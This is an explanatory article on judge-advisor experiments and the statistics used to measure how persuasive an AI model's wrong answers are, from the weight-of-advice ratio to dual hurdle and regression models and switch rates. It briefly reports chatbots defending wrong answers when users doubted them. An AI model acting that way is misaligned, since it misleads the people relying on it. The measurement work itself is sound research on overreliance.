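# Using Judge-Advisor Experiments to Measure How Persuasive AI Errors Are

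## How judge-advisor experiments work

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice about it and then answers again. Psychologists developed the method in the 1990s to measure how much other people's opinions influence someone's judgment. The person who answers is called the judge and makes the final decision alone. The advisor, who gives the advice, may be a person or an AI model. Researchers compare the judge's two answers to measure how much the advice influenced the judge. They can use the same comparison to measure how far an AI model's wrong answer moves people away from a right one.

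Wrong advice does harm only when a person accepts it. AI systems that act without a person in between are a different case, so *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisors, excludes them. Because harm depends on acceptance, a model's error rate alone does not measure the danger. Suppose one model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept a fifth of those errors. A second model gets 4 wrong, but its wrong answers are so convincing that users accept three quarters of them. The first model leaves its users with 2 wrong answers per hundred questions and the second leaves them with 3, although any accuracy test would rank the second model higher. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong AI advice overreliance, and a benchmark without human participants cannot measure it.

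### The three steps

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a simple version of the experiment. Thirty undergraduates sat at computers and estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The computer then took them through all the questions again, showing each student their own earlier estimate (1905, in Yaniv's sample question) beside the estimate of an "advisor K" (1830), and the student typed a final answer. The computer drew the advice at random from fifty estimates that other people had made in an earlier study. The students never saw the correct dates, and they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

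A simpler study would skip the initial answer, show people the advice and count how many end up agreeing with it. This count, called compliance, includes both people whom the advice persuaded and people who would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer from an AI model and 40 of them finish with that answer. If 30 of the 40 had already chosen it before seeing the advice, the model persuaded at most 10 people. When the wrong answer is a popular misconception, compliance can be very high even if the advice persuades no one.

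A comparison group that receives no advice would reveal the same problem, but only on average. Each judge's first answer reveals it for that person and shows whether they were right to begin with, so researchers can distinguish judges who lost a right answer by adopting the model's wrong one from those who replaced one wrong answer with another. The first answers also give a rough measure of knowledge, which Yaniv used to divide the students into better-informed and worse-informed halves.

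When the answers are numbers, researchers usually express the change as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates 70, receives advice of 110 and settles on 90, the judge has moved 20 of the 40 units between the first estimate and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

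This formula does not include the right answer. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.5 whether the truth is 100, so that the judge's error shrinks from 30 to 10, or 72, so that the error grows from 2 to 18. To measure how persuasive errors are, researchers therefore have to calculate the weight separately for the questions on which the advice was wrong. The formula also works poorly in some cases, such as when a judge moves away from the advice, and it does not apply to a choice between options such as yes and no.

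### Where the method came from, and its most stable result

Later researchers credit the judge-advisor set-up to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) examined why people take advice at all. Participants received a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then stopped getting feedback and were offered advice. They took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as people who want to be accurate would. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer read as a way of sharing responsibility. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices. People seemed reluctant to refuse help completely, and if that holds for AI advisors, a model's errors will have some influence even on users who have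 good reason to think they know better.

The shifts were still small. By Yaniv's account of the study, they covered about 20–30% of the distance to the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this pattern egocentric discounting, in which people give advice less weight than their own first estimate. In the 2004 experiment, the mean weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

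Psychologists have generally treated discounting advice as a mistake, and the Suez question shows why. The canal opened in 1869. The estimates of 1905 and 1830 are each more than thirty years off, but their midpoint is off by less than two. Two people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth, so a judge who knows about as much as the advisor should on average move halfway toward the advice. A judge should move further if the advisor is an expert. When the advisor happens to be wrong on the question at hand, moving less would usually have been better, but the judge isn't told which answers are wrong.

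*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way to the advice. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the spread of results suggested that studies in which judges moved less had gone unpublished. Sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variance, and the rest came from differences between studies and between conditions within them, so the 39% average is a poor forecast for any particular new advisor.

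What judges were told about the advisor made the clearest difference to how far they moved toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues treat the low and neutral conditions as equivalent in their discussion, although their regression found a difference that was just statistically significant. They also conclude that perceived accuracy, not actual accuracy, independently predicted how much weight judges gave the advice. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects and so left it out of the combined analysis.

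Still, a judge who cannot check the advice must rely mostly on the description of the advisor. If a company truthfully tells users that its model is highly accurate, they will probably give more weight to all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

Yaniv's third study is more relevant to errors because half of the advice pointed away from the truth and half pointed toward it. In the study, 76 people answered 24 questions, and a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each first estimate or subtracting it. Averaged over the three distances Yaniv used, the better-informed judges gave a weight of about 0.31 to helpful advice and 0.23 to misleading advice, while the less informed judges gave about 0.37 and 0.32. People could tell the two apart only slightly, and misleading advice had most of the influence that helpful advice had.

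### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger propose that judges discount advice because they have access to their own reasons but not the advisor's. A student who guesses 1905 for the Suez Canal can recall what led to that guess, but doesn't know why the advisor said 1830. On this account, people who know less should discount advice less, because they have fewer reasons to recall. Yaniv found this in the first experiment, where the better-informed half gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half gave it 0.33.

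There are other possible explanations for why judges favor their own estimates over advice. People may think they are better than others at most things, including estimation, or they may feel committed to an answer once they have given it. Yaniv argued that a general sense of superiority does not readily explain why judges give more weight to good advice than to poor advice, or why less knowledgeable judges give advice more weight. Yaniv also argued against commitment, because the students typed their answers in private, had a financial incentive to be accurate and did not have to justify themselves. This second argument seems less decisive, since a person can be attached to an answer without an audience. The first estimate may also act as an anchor, from which people adjust too little.

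Other work argues that discounting advice is not a mistake. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, grants that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that too much trust can do them serious harm outside the laboratory. *Decision-making for a social world* makes an evolutionary argument that people's own perception and memory serve their interests, while other people may have an interest in misleading them. On this view, people bring a habit of caution to the experiment that suits ordinary life but makes them do slightly worse when every advisor is honest.

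These accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, they should be much less resistant to an advisor that can produce fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. If they discount it out of caution about other people's motives, their response to AI should depend largely on whether they think a machine has motives to worry about. The classic experiments cannot settle this because in 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues collected, judge and advisor interacted through a computer, usually once and anonymously, and the advice was a numerical estimate.

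### When the advisor is an algorithm

Two sets of experiments from before the chatbot era tested how people treat advice from a machine, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. Some participants first watched the model make fifteen forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others made fifteen forecasts themselves with the same feedback, others did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

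The model forecast more accurately than the participants in all five studies. In the two studies about airline passengers, the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and so seen it err, chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, although in one of the four relevant studies the difference for that group was not statistically significant. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human forecaster after seeing larger ones. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reaction algorithm aversion.

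The experiment made participants hand over all ten forecasts or none, and it did not measure the weight of advice. Judges in a judge-advisor experiment never face that choice, because they can always modify the advice. This difference may matter a good deal, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

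In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor method, giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read advice that he weighed 163 pounds and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who believed it was the average guess of earlier participants. People also gave more weight to advice attributed to an algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, who on average expected people to prefer the human advice, to predict the result of the attraction experiment.

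The preference had limits. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources. After receiving the algorithm's advice, they were less accurate than lay people who had received the same advice.

Differences in study design explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues pointed out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg's team also reran the no-feedback version of the airline task with 403 people, and 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. So people seem to trust algorithms fairly well at first, though less when the alternative is their own judgment, and to lose that trust quickly once they see mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger had found something similar for human advisors, whose good reputations were easier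 to lose than to gain.

People's reactions to advice also depend on the kind of task. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people preferred human advisors for naming the emotion on a face and AI advisors for addition and subtraction. The paper avoids sorting reactions into aversion and appreciation, which seems right given these results.

The important variable in measuring AI errors is whether the judge finds out about them. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. People often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, and many will never learn that the reply was wrong, so the error does not lower their trust. We cannot tell from the older experiments how high that trust is for today's models. Their algorithms were statistical formulas and averages of people's guesses,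 and most of the advice in the appreciation experiments was close to the truth. Chatbots in more recent experiments have defended wrong answers when judges doubted them, which none of those earlier advisors could do.

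## The weight-of-advice formula and its faults

The weight of advice is the change in the judge's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate, and most of its faults come from that division. If the advice equals the first estimate, the divisor is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, small changes in the judge's estimate can produce almost any weight. Suppose a judge first estimates 70, receives advice of 72 and settles on 75. The weight is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. A final answer of 68 would have given −1. Either change may have had nothing to do with the advice, because the judge may have remembered a relevant fact or had second thoughts.

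A single trial like this can distort a judge's average. Nine weights of 0.3 and one of 2.5 have a mean of 0.52, so a judge who moves less than a third of the way on nine of ten questions looks like one who usually moves more than halfway. The same 5-unit change would have given a weight of 0.125 if the advice had been 40 units away.

### What truncating and dropping do to the mean

Many researchers truncate extreme values, changing negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did this in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* and noted that such values usually make up less than 5% of cases.

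Truncation removes the 2.5 but introduces a bias. A judge who ignores the advice but whose second answers vary a little might have a weight of −0.4 on one question and 0.4 on another. The mean is correctly 0, but truncation changes the weights to 0 and 0.4, which raises the mean to 0.2. Near full adoption, truncation lowers the mean instead. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 become 0.8 and 1, and the mean falls from 1 to 0.9. The bias near zero matters more for measuring AI errors, because it makes a wrong answer that persuaded nobody look slightly persuasive. Truncation also hides any judge who distrusted the model enough to move away from its answer.

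The other common remedy is to drop trials in which the advice was very close to the first estimate. Researchers already have to drop trials in which the two are equal, because the formula is undefined there. But a judge whose first estimate nearly matches a model's wrong answer probably shares the model's mistake, so dropping the trial removes someone whose mistake the model may have reinforced. The remaining judges disagreed with the model, so they are a reasonable group for studying persuasion. However, if two models give different wrong answers, researchers will drop different judges for each, and the models' averages will describe different people.

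How much these choices matter depends on the data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast quantities for a city government, such as the number of applications to a grant program, and then showed them a preset recommendation attributed to the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They calculated the average weight with and without truncation and with four different minimum distances. Across these calculations, the average was 0.38 or 0.39 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.42 to 0.45 for the human expert. The cleaning rules hardly mattered because close advice was rare. Requiring a distance of at least five units removed only 3 of 414 rounds. Close advice should be more common when knowledgeable judges answer on a narrow scale.

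A third remedy changes the formula. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology professionals who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI model's prediction. They used a normalized version of the weight:

normalized weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This score always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the first estimate is 70 and the advice is 110, a final answer of 80 scores 0.25, and so does a final answer of 50, which is 20 units further from the advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, any change scores exactly 0.5. The mean in the pathology study was 0.51, which Rosbach and colleagues read as a moderate pull toward the AI's predictions. Some of that is probably noise, because few people give identical estimates two weeks apart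 and the formula counts any change as some use of the advice.

### What an average weight can hide

Suppose ten judges receive the same wrong answer and their mean weight is 0.4. All ten may have moved 40% of the way toward the answer, or four may have adopted it completely while six ignored it. If they were estimating a drug dose and the model's figure was dangerously high, the first case produces ten moderately high doses and the second produces four dangerous ones.

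Real data usually contain a mixture. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, credit Soll and Larrick with pointing out that weights tend to form three clusters: one at exactly 0, one at exactly 1 and one in between. Himmelstein and Budescu found all three clusters in each of the three studies they reanalyzed. Their dual hurdle model treats the clusters as the result of two successive stages. (A hurdle model, in statistics, uses one process to determine whether a value is zero and another to determine its size. This one has two hurdles because it treats exact ones separately too.)

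In the first stage, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. The model gives each choice a probability:

P(decline) = eᵃ ÷ (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

P(adopt) = eᵇ ÷ (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

P(compromise) = 1 ÷ (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

The quantities a and b are sums of predictors, such as the advice distance or the advisor's competence, each multiplied by a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the data. Raising a makes declining more likely relative to compromising, and raising b makes adopting more likely relative to compromising.

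The second stage applies only to judges who compromise. Their weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies entirely between 0 and 1. It has a mean, μ, and a precision, φ, which describes how tightly the weights cluster around the mean. Both can depend on the same predictors, through μ = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶜ) and φ = eᵈ, where c and d are again weighted sums. Because declining contributes a weight of 0 and adopting contributes 1, the overall average follows directly:

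mean weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

If 30% of judges decline the advice, 15% adopt it and 55% compromise by moving 45% of the way on average, the mean weight of advice is 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.4. If 60% decline and 40% adopt, the mean is also 0.4. Researchers can use the model to distinguish these cases and tell, for example, whether a warning label lowers the mean because more people reject the wrong answer or because those who compromise move less.

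Separating the stages has changed the interpretation of earlier findings. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave extra weight to algorithms. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, this was because people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright in the first stage, not because those who compromised moved further. This pattern would be worrying for AI errors, since someone who adopts a wrong answer outright keeps nothing of a better first estimate.

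In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An evaluator therefore can't use these averages to predict how many people will adopt a particular model's errors.

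The model's beta distribution only covers weights between 0 and 1, so researchers still have to truncate or drop weights outside that range. Truncated weights then count as declining or adopting the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu also describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgment. That is plausible, but researchers cannot tell from the final answers alone how much effort went into them.

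### How distance changes the weight

Psychologists long thought that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own estimate. Yaniv found this in 2004 after sorting advice into near, intermediate and far. Schultze and colleagues suspected that three broad categories would hide what happens when advice is very close to a person's own estimate, so they varied the distance in small steps.

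Each of the six experiments had between 27 and 104 participants. In the first, students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. They believed that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier study, but a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5 percentage points. In other experiments, participants estimated the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history, and some of these experiments extended the range of adjustments to 150%.

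The weight was low for advice very near the first estimate, rose steeply with distance and then declined slowly. In the combined data, the fitted curve peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the first estimate. The rise was statistically significant in all six experiments. The decline was much weaker, and was significant in only three experiments and not in the combined data. Yaniv's finding that far advice gets less weight may well be right, but the effect is small over the range that Schultze and colleagues tested.

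Near advice had a low average weight mainly because people ignored it. In the experiment with capitals, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest. In a later version with a wider range, they ignored moderately distant advice about 20% of the time if the advisor seemed competent and almost 40% of the time if the advisor had supposedly ranked 78th. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small difference as no difference. Someone who guesses 1,000 kilometers and reads 1,050 may see no reason to change their estimate. The dual hurdle reanalysis supports this, since it traces the low weight of near advice to the decision to decline it.

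The result looks quite different when measured by how far people moved toward the advice. In every experiment, this movement kept increasing with the advice's distance from their initial estimate, mostly in a straight line. Only the sixth experiment showed a clear flattening, and none showed far advice moving people less than moderately distant advice. Yaniv had based the original prediction on social judgment theory, which says that a message very different from someone's opinion should change it less than a moderately different one. These results count against that theory.

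Advice can raise a person's confidence even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Confidence rose most when the advice was close to the first estimate, even though most students left their estimate unchanged in those cases. In the first experiment, the gain disappeared once the advice was 35–40% away from the first estimate. The effect was less consistent for the weaker advisor, and one experiment found no significant relationship between distance and confidence for that advisor.

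This makes the formula an incomplete measure of harm. If a judge holds a misconception and asks a model that repeats it, the weight of advice is zero or undefined, yet the judge becomes more certain of a wrong answer and perhaps less inclined to check it. Schultze and colleagues point out that agreement justifies extra confidence only if the two estimates are independent and neither is badly biased. A model trained on the same popular sources that the judge learned from may not meet that condition, so an evaluation that omits confidence will miss some of the influence of the model's errors.

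However, adding a question between the advice and the final answer can apparently change the behavior that researchers want to measure. In the sixth experiment, half of the participants rated how similar the advice was to their own estimate before they gave a final answer, and they gave the advice about 8 percentage points less weight than the others did. It is therefore safer to ask about confidence alongside each estimate and to use the same questions for every model.

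The advisors in these experiments gave a number without reasons, so its distance from the judge's own estimate was one of the few clues to its quality. Schultze and colleagues expected that plausibility might matter more than distance if advisors could explain themselves. A chatbot can give reasons for a figure far from the judge's own, so the slow decline in weight with distance may not hold for its advice.

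### Why wrong advice can get less weight and do more damage

A judge who knows something about the subject will usually start fairly close to the truth, so a badly wrong answer will be far from the first estimate. Suppose the truth is 104 and the judge first estimates 100. Good advice of 110 gets a weight of 0.6 and moves the judge 6 units, to 106. Wrong advice of 140 gets a weight of only 0.25, but it moves the judge 10 units, to 110. The good advice reduces the judge's error from 4 to 2, and the wrong advice increases it from 4 to 6. Someone comparing only the weights would conclude that the judge had resisted the wrong advice fairly well.

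The same problem arises when researchers compare two models. A model with large errors may have a lower average weight on its wrong answers than a model with small errors, yet still move people further from the truth. In that case, reporting only the weight would make the model with large errors look less harmful than the other.

Movement is not a complete measure of harm either, because wrong advice can still bring a judge closer to the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri measure the change in accuracy directly by subtracting the final error from the first error:

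improvement = |first − truth| − |final − truth|

The weight measures how readily judges accept the advice, the movement measures how far it shifts them, and the improvement shows whether the shift made them more accurate. A negative improvement means the judge became less accurate. A study of AI errors needs all three because, on the same trial, the weight can be high while the movement is small or the improvement is negative.

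Movement and improvement are measured in the units of each question, so it is hard to average results in kilometers with results in calories. Schultze and colleagues divided movement by the first estimate, but this does not work for dates, because 5% of the year 1869 is 93 years. For historical events, they instead scaled the advice distance by how far off an earlier group of 30 people had been on the same event. Evaluators could scale movement the same way. A ten-year shift would then count for more on a question that most people answer within five years than on one they typically miss by fifty.

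*Stuck on Suggestions* provides evidence from real AI errors. The model's tumor cell counts were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly the experts' final answers followed the AI's predictions, separately for predictions closer to the truth than the expert's own estimate and for those further away. The AI's weight was 0.74 for the better predictions and 0.30 for the worse ones. The experts apparently distinguished good predictions from bad much more successfully than Yaniv's students had, but the bad ones still had a clear influence.

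The gap between 0.74 and 0.30 may exaggerate the experts' skill at telling good predictions from bad ones. If the experts had ignored the AI and looked at each image afresh, their second estimates would still tend to fall near the truth, as would the AI's better predictions. The two would be correlated across the images, and the regression would show influence where there was none. A group that estimated twice without advice would show how large this effect is, but everyone in the study saw the AI's predictions in the second session. The usual judge-advisor experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because judges revise at once, often with their first estimate still in front of them. The experts may also have given the bad predictions less weight because those predictions were far from their own estimates, rather than because they recognized them as wrong.

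### Regression alternatives to the ratio

Several research groups have proposed replacing the ratio with regression, which estimates how well the first estimate and the advice together predict the final answer. Regression does not divide by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, so advice close to the first estimate no longer produces huge values.

The simplest version, pooled least squares, looks for one weight that fits every trial as well as possible. For each trial it predicts that the judge will move w times the advice distance, and it chooses the w that makes the sum of the squared prediction errors smallest. The solution is:

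w = sum of (distance × movement) ÷ sum of (distance²)

Both distance and movement keep their signs here. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the pooled weight equals an average of the individual weights in which each trial counts in proportion to its squared distance. In the example above, the judge moved 6 units at a distance of 10 in one trial and 10 units at a distance of 40 in the other. The ordinary average of the two weights, 0.6 and 0.25, is 0.425. The pooled weight is (60 + 400) ÷ (100 + 1,600), or 0.27, because the far trial counts 16 times as much as the near one.

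The choice between pooled and averaged weights can reverse a ranking. In the city forecasting data that Liu and Sinchaisri collected, enterprise AI ranked first by pooled weight, at 0.65, while personal AI and the human expert each had 0.55. It ranked last when weights of advice were averaged from the same people's answers, after truncation and the exclusion of distances below five units. Those averages were 0.38 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. Neither ranking is established, because the pooled weight for enterprise AI could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79, and none of the differences between the averaged weights was statistically significant.

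All three pooled weights were higher than the averages, which suggests that people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first forecasts. This is possibly because the people furthest from the advice had made forecasts that were little more than guesses and had no reason to defend them.

Pooled least squares assumes one weight for every judge at every distance, which the distance experiments and the three clusters both contradict. It also lets a few trials dominate when the advice is far from the judge's first estimate. When Liu and Sinchaisri added five participants they had excluded from the main analysis, the weight for enterprise AI rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The emphasis on distant trials has some appeal for studying AI errors, because wrong answers often do the most damage there. But the pooled weight describes large disagreements much better than it describes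 the typical judge.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a version that lets the weight vary. They object that the ratio mixes what comes from outside the revision, such as the advice, with its result, the judge's updated belief. Their model keeps the final answer on one side:

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × first + random error

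w = average weight + adjustment for this judge + adjustment for this question + effects of the conditions

The adjustments for judges and questions are the "mixed effects" in the model's name. They account for some people trusting advice more in general, and for some questions leading everyone to trust it more, so that neither difference is mistaken for an effect of the advisor. To study errors, a researcher can add a condition that marks whether the advice was wrong. If the average weight is 0.45 for right answers and the effect of a wrong answer is −0.10, wrong answers have an average weight of 0.35, and the model also estimates how uncertain that difference is. *Stuck on Suggestions* used a more limited model, in which experts could differ in how high their estimates were overall but not in how much weight they gave the AI. It estimated the two weights separately, without requiring them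 to add up to 1, and found 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Mixed-effects regression can lead to different conclusions than the dual hurdle model. In a poster on the same method, Rebholz (2023) reanalyzed the experiment in which Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security experts. In that reanalysis, lay people gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while experts did not distinguish between them. Himmelstein and Budescu found that both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt algorithmic advice outright. Both results can be true, since a few more experts could adopt the algorithm's advice without changing the experts' average weight much.

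The method's main weakness is that standard mixed-effects models assume people's weights follow a bell curve around an average, which is a poor description if judges mostly choose either 0 or 1. The models also assume that random error is similar in size across questions, so researchers first need to put questions with different units on a common scale. If distance affects the weight, they have to add it to the model.

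Dalal and Baines (2023) recommend polynomial regression, which drops the idea of a single weight. Their proposal was a commentary on a review of advice research, and in a reply, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *The Methodology and Theory of Future Research on Advice-Based Decisions*, welcomed it as an addition to the field's methods. In its usual form, polynomial regression predicts the final answer from the first estimate, the advice, the square of each and their product:

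final = b₀ + b₁ × first + b₂ × advice + b₃ × first² + b₄ × first × advice + b₅ × advice²

If b₁ and b₂ add up to 1 and the other coefficients are zero, this is the weighted average, and b₂ is the weight of advice. Otherwise, the pull of the advice depends on the values of the initial estimate and the advice. For instance, high advice might move people more than low advice does. The method therefore tests whether the weight is constant, while using the ratio requires assuming that it is.

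The usual form of polynomial regression still fits the distance effect poorly. Suppose people discount far advice equally whether above or below their first estimate. Squared terms cannot represent this, because the square of a distance is the same in both directions while the judge's movement changes sign. A researcher would need to add cubed terms or a separate term for distance. Polynomial regression also needs more data than the ratio, since it estimates six coefficients and the ratio involves none. Its estimates become unstable when the first estimate and the advice are closely related. Rosbach and colleagues raise this last problem for regression in general. It is likely to occur whenever the judge's estimate and the model's advice are both informative about the answer, and it is built into experiments that generate the advice from the judge's first estimate.

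The dual hurdle model is best for finding how many people adopt an error outright, and mixed-effects regression is better for testing whether wrong advice gets less weight than right advice across many judges and questions. If researchers publish every first estimate, piece of advice and final answer, others can apply any of these methods, as the reanalyses of Logg's and Schultze's data show.

### How reliable the measure is

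In psychology, a measure is reliable if it ranks people consistently, so that those who rely heavily on advice for some questions also do so for others. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß checked this with open data from three published experiments that had 344 participants in total. They compared advice taking with two similar effects, anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls estimates toward it, and hindsight bias, in which knowing the right answer changes people's memory of their own earlier estimate. Reliability was high for advice taking, moderate for hindsight bias and absent for anchoring. The experiments differed in setting, subject matter and how they calculated the scores. These differences could not fully explain the gap, but the team planned a second study that would measure all three effects in the same way.

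This reliability suggests that a person's weight of advice reflects a stable tendency, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to identify the users most at risk from AI errors. But measuring it takes many questions per person. Liu and Sinchaisri had only two rounds for each source, so they did not try to estimate individual weights. The average can also be biased even when reliability is high, because truncation can raise everyone's score without changing their order much. And because the finding concerns advice in general, a person who is consistent in how much advice they take may still be inconsistent in how well they reject wrong answers. That would have to be measured on wrong answers alone.

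## Measuring movement toward a wrong choice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together usually wants a yes or a no. The weight of advice does not apply to such questions, since the judge can only keep the first answer or change it. Researchers therefore count how often judges change their answers. Many also ask judges how confident they are, since a judge can become much less sure without changing the answer.

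To count changes toward a wrong answer, researchers have to know which answer the model gave and whether it was right. This is harder with chatbots than with older systems. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Most experiments avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers.

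### Three measures from the same answers

Suppose eight judges answer a question with two options, A and B, where A is right. They rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then answer again after a model argues for B.

| Judge | First answer and confidence | Final answer and confidence | Confidence change toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 90 | A, 80 | +5 |
| 2 | A, 80 | A, 80 | 0 |
| 3 | A, 60 | A, 20 | +20 |
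| 4 | A, 40 | B, 60 | +50 |
| 5 | A, 20 | B, 70 | +45 |
| 6 | A, 10 | B, 50 | +30 |
| 7 | B, 50 | B, 80 | +15 |
| 8 | B, 30 | B, 70 | +20 |

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the judge switches to the advisor's answer. Three of the six judges who initially disagreed with the model adopted its answer, B, so the switch rate is 50%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "persuader success".

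Compliance is the share of all final answers that match the advisor's. It is 62.5% here (five of eight) because it includes judges 7 and 8, who chose B from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both measures under the names switch fraction and agreement fraction.

Directional confidence change puts both answers on one scale, from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's answer). Judge 4 starts at −40 and ends at +60, a move of 100 points. The largest possible move is 200 points, so Jones and colleagues halve every change to make the measure run from −100 to +100. Judge 4 therefore scores +50. The average for the six judges who disagreed is +25.

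Compliance and the switch rate can differ greatly in real data. In Kornowicz and Thommes's *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), 216 people predicted whether patients had heart disease and whether the home team had won a football match. Their first answers matched the AI model's on 69% of the tasks. The researchers showed the model's answer only on the other 2,669 tasks, where people switched to it 45% of the time. Compliance was therefore about 83%, although the advice changed only 14% of all decisions.

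Compliance is also a poor measure of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two thirds of the recommendations of a model that is right two thirds of the time. If they follow all the right recommendations and correct the wrong ones, all their decisions are right. If they follow all the wrong recommendations and only half of the right ones, their accuracy is 33%.

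Confidence change captures effects that the switch rate misses. Judge 3 still answers A but has lost most of their confidence in that answer, and a second wrong answer from the AI might change their mind. The changes for judges 7 and 8 are best reported separately, because reinforcing an error is a different harm from causing one.

Average changes in confidence are harder to compare across groups than switching rates, because a confident judge has further to move. Someone who starts at −90 can score up to +95, while someone who starts at −10 can score no more than +55. Two groups can therefore rank differently on switching rate and average movement. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, unsure judges switched 79% of the time and moved 33 points on average. Judges in their fourth experiment were much more confident, and they switched 60% of the time but moved 54 points on average.

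### How many judges would have switched anyway

Some judges change their answers without any help from an advisor. A person who guessed may guess again, and on a two-option question the second guess will differ from the first about half the time. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the judge's first confidence, from 0 to 1. Under the formula, a judge repeats the first answer with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin, so the baseline rate of switching by chance falls from 50% at c = 0 to zero at c = 1. For the questions on which participants in the first experiment were least sure, c averaged 0.21, which gives a baseline of about 40%. At c = 0.95 the baseline is 2.5%. A switch rate of 45% would therefore be slightly above chance at c = 0.21 but far above it at c = 0.95.

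In the invented data, the six judges who disagreed had an average confidence of 0.5, so the baseline is 25%. Under the formula, chance accounts for half of the observed switching.

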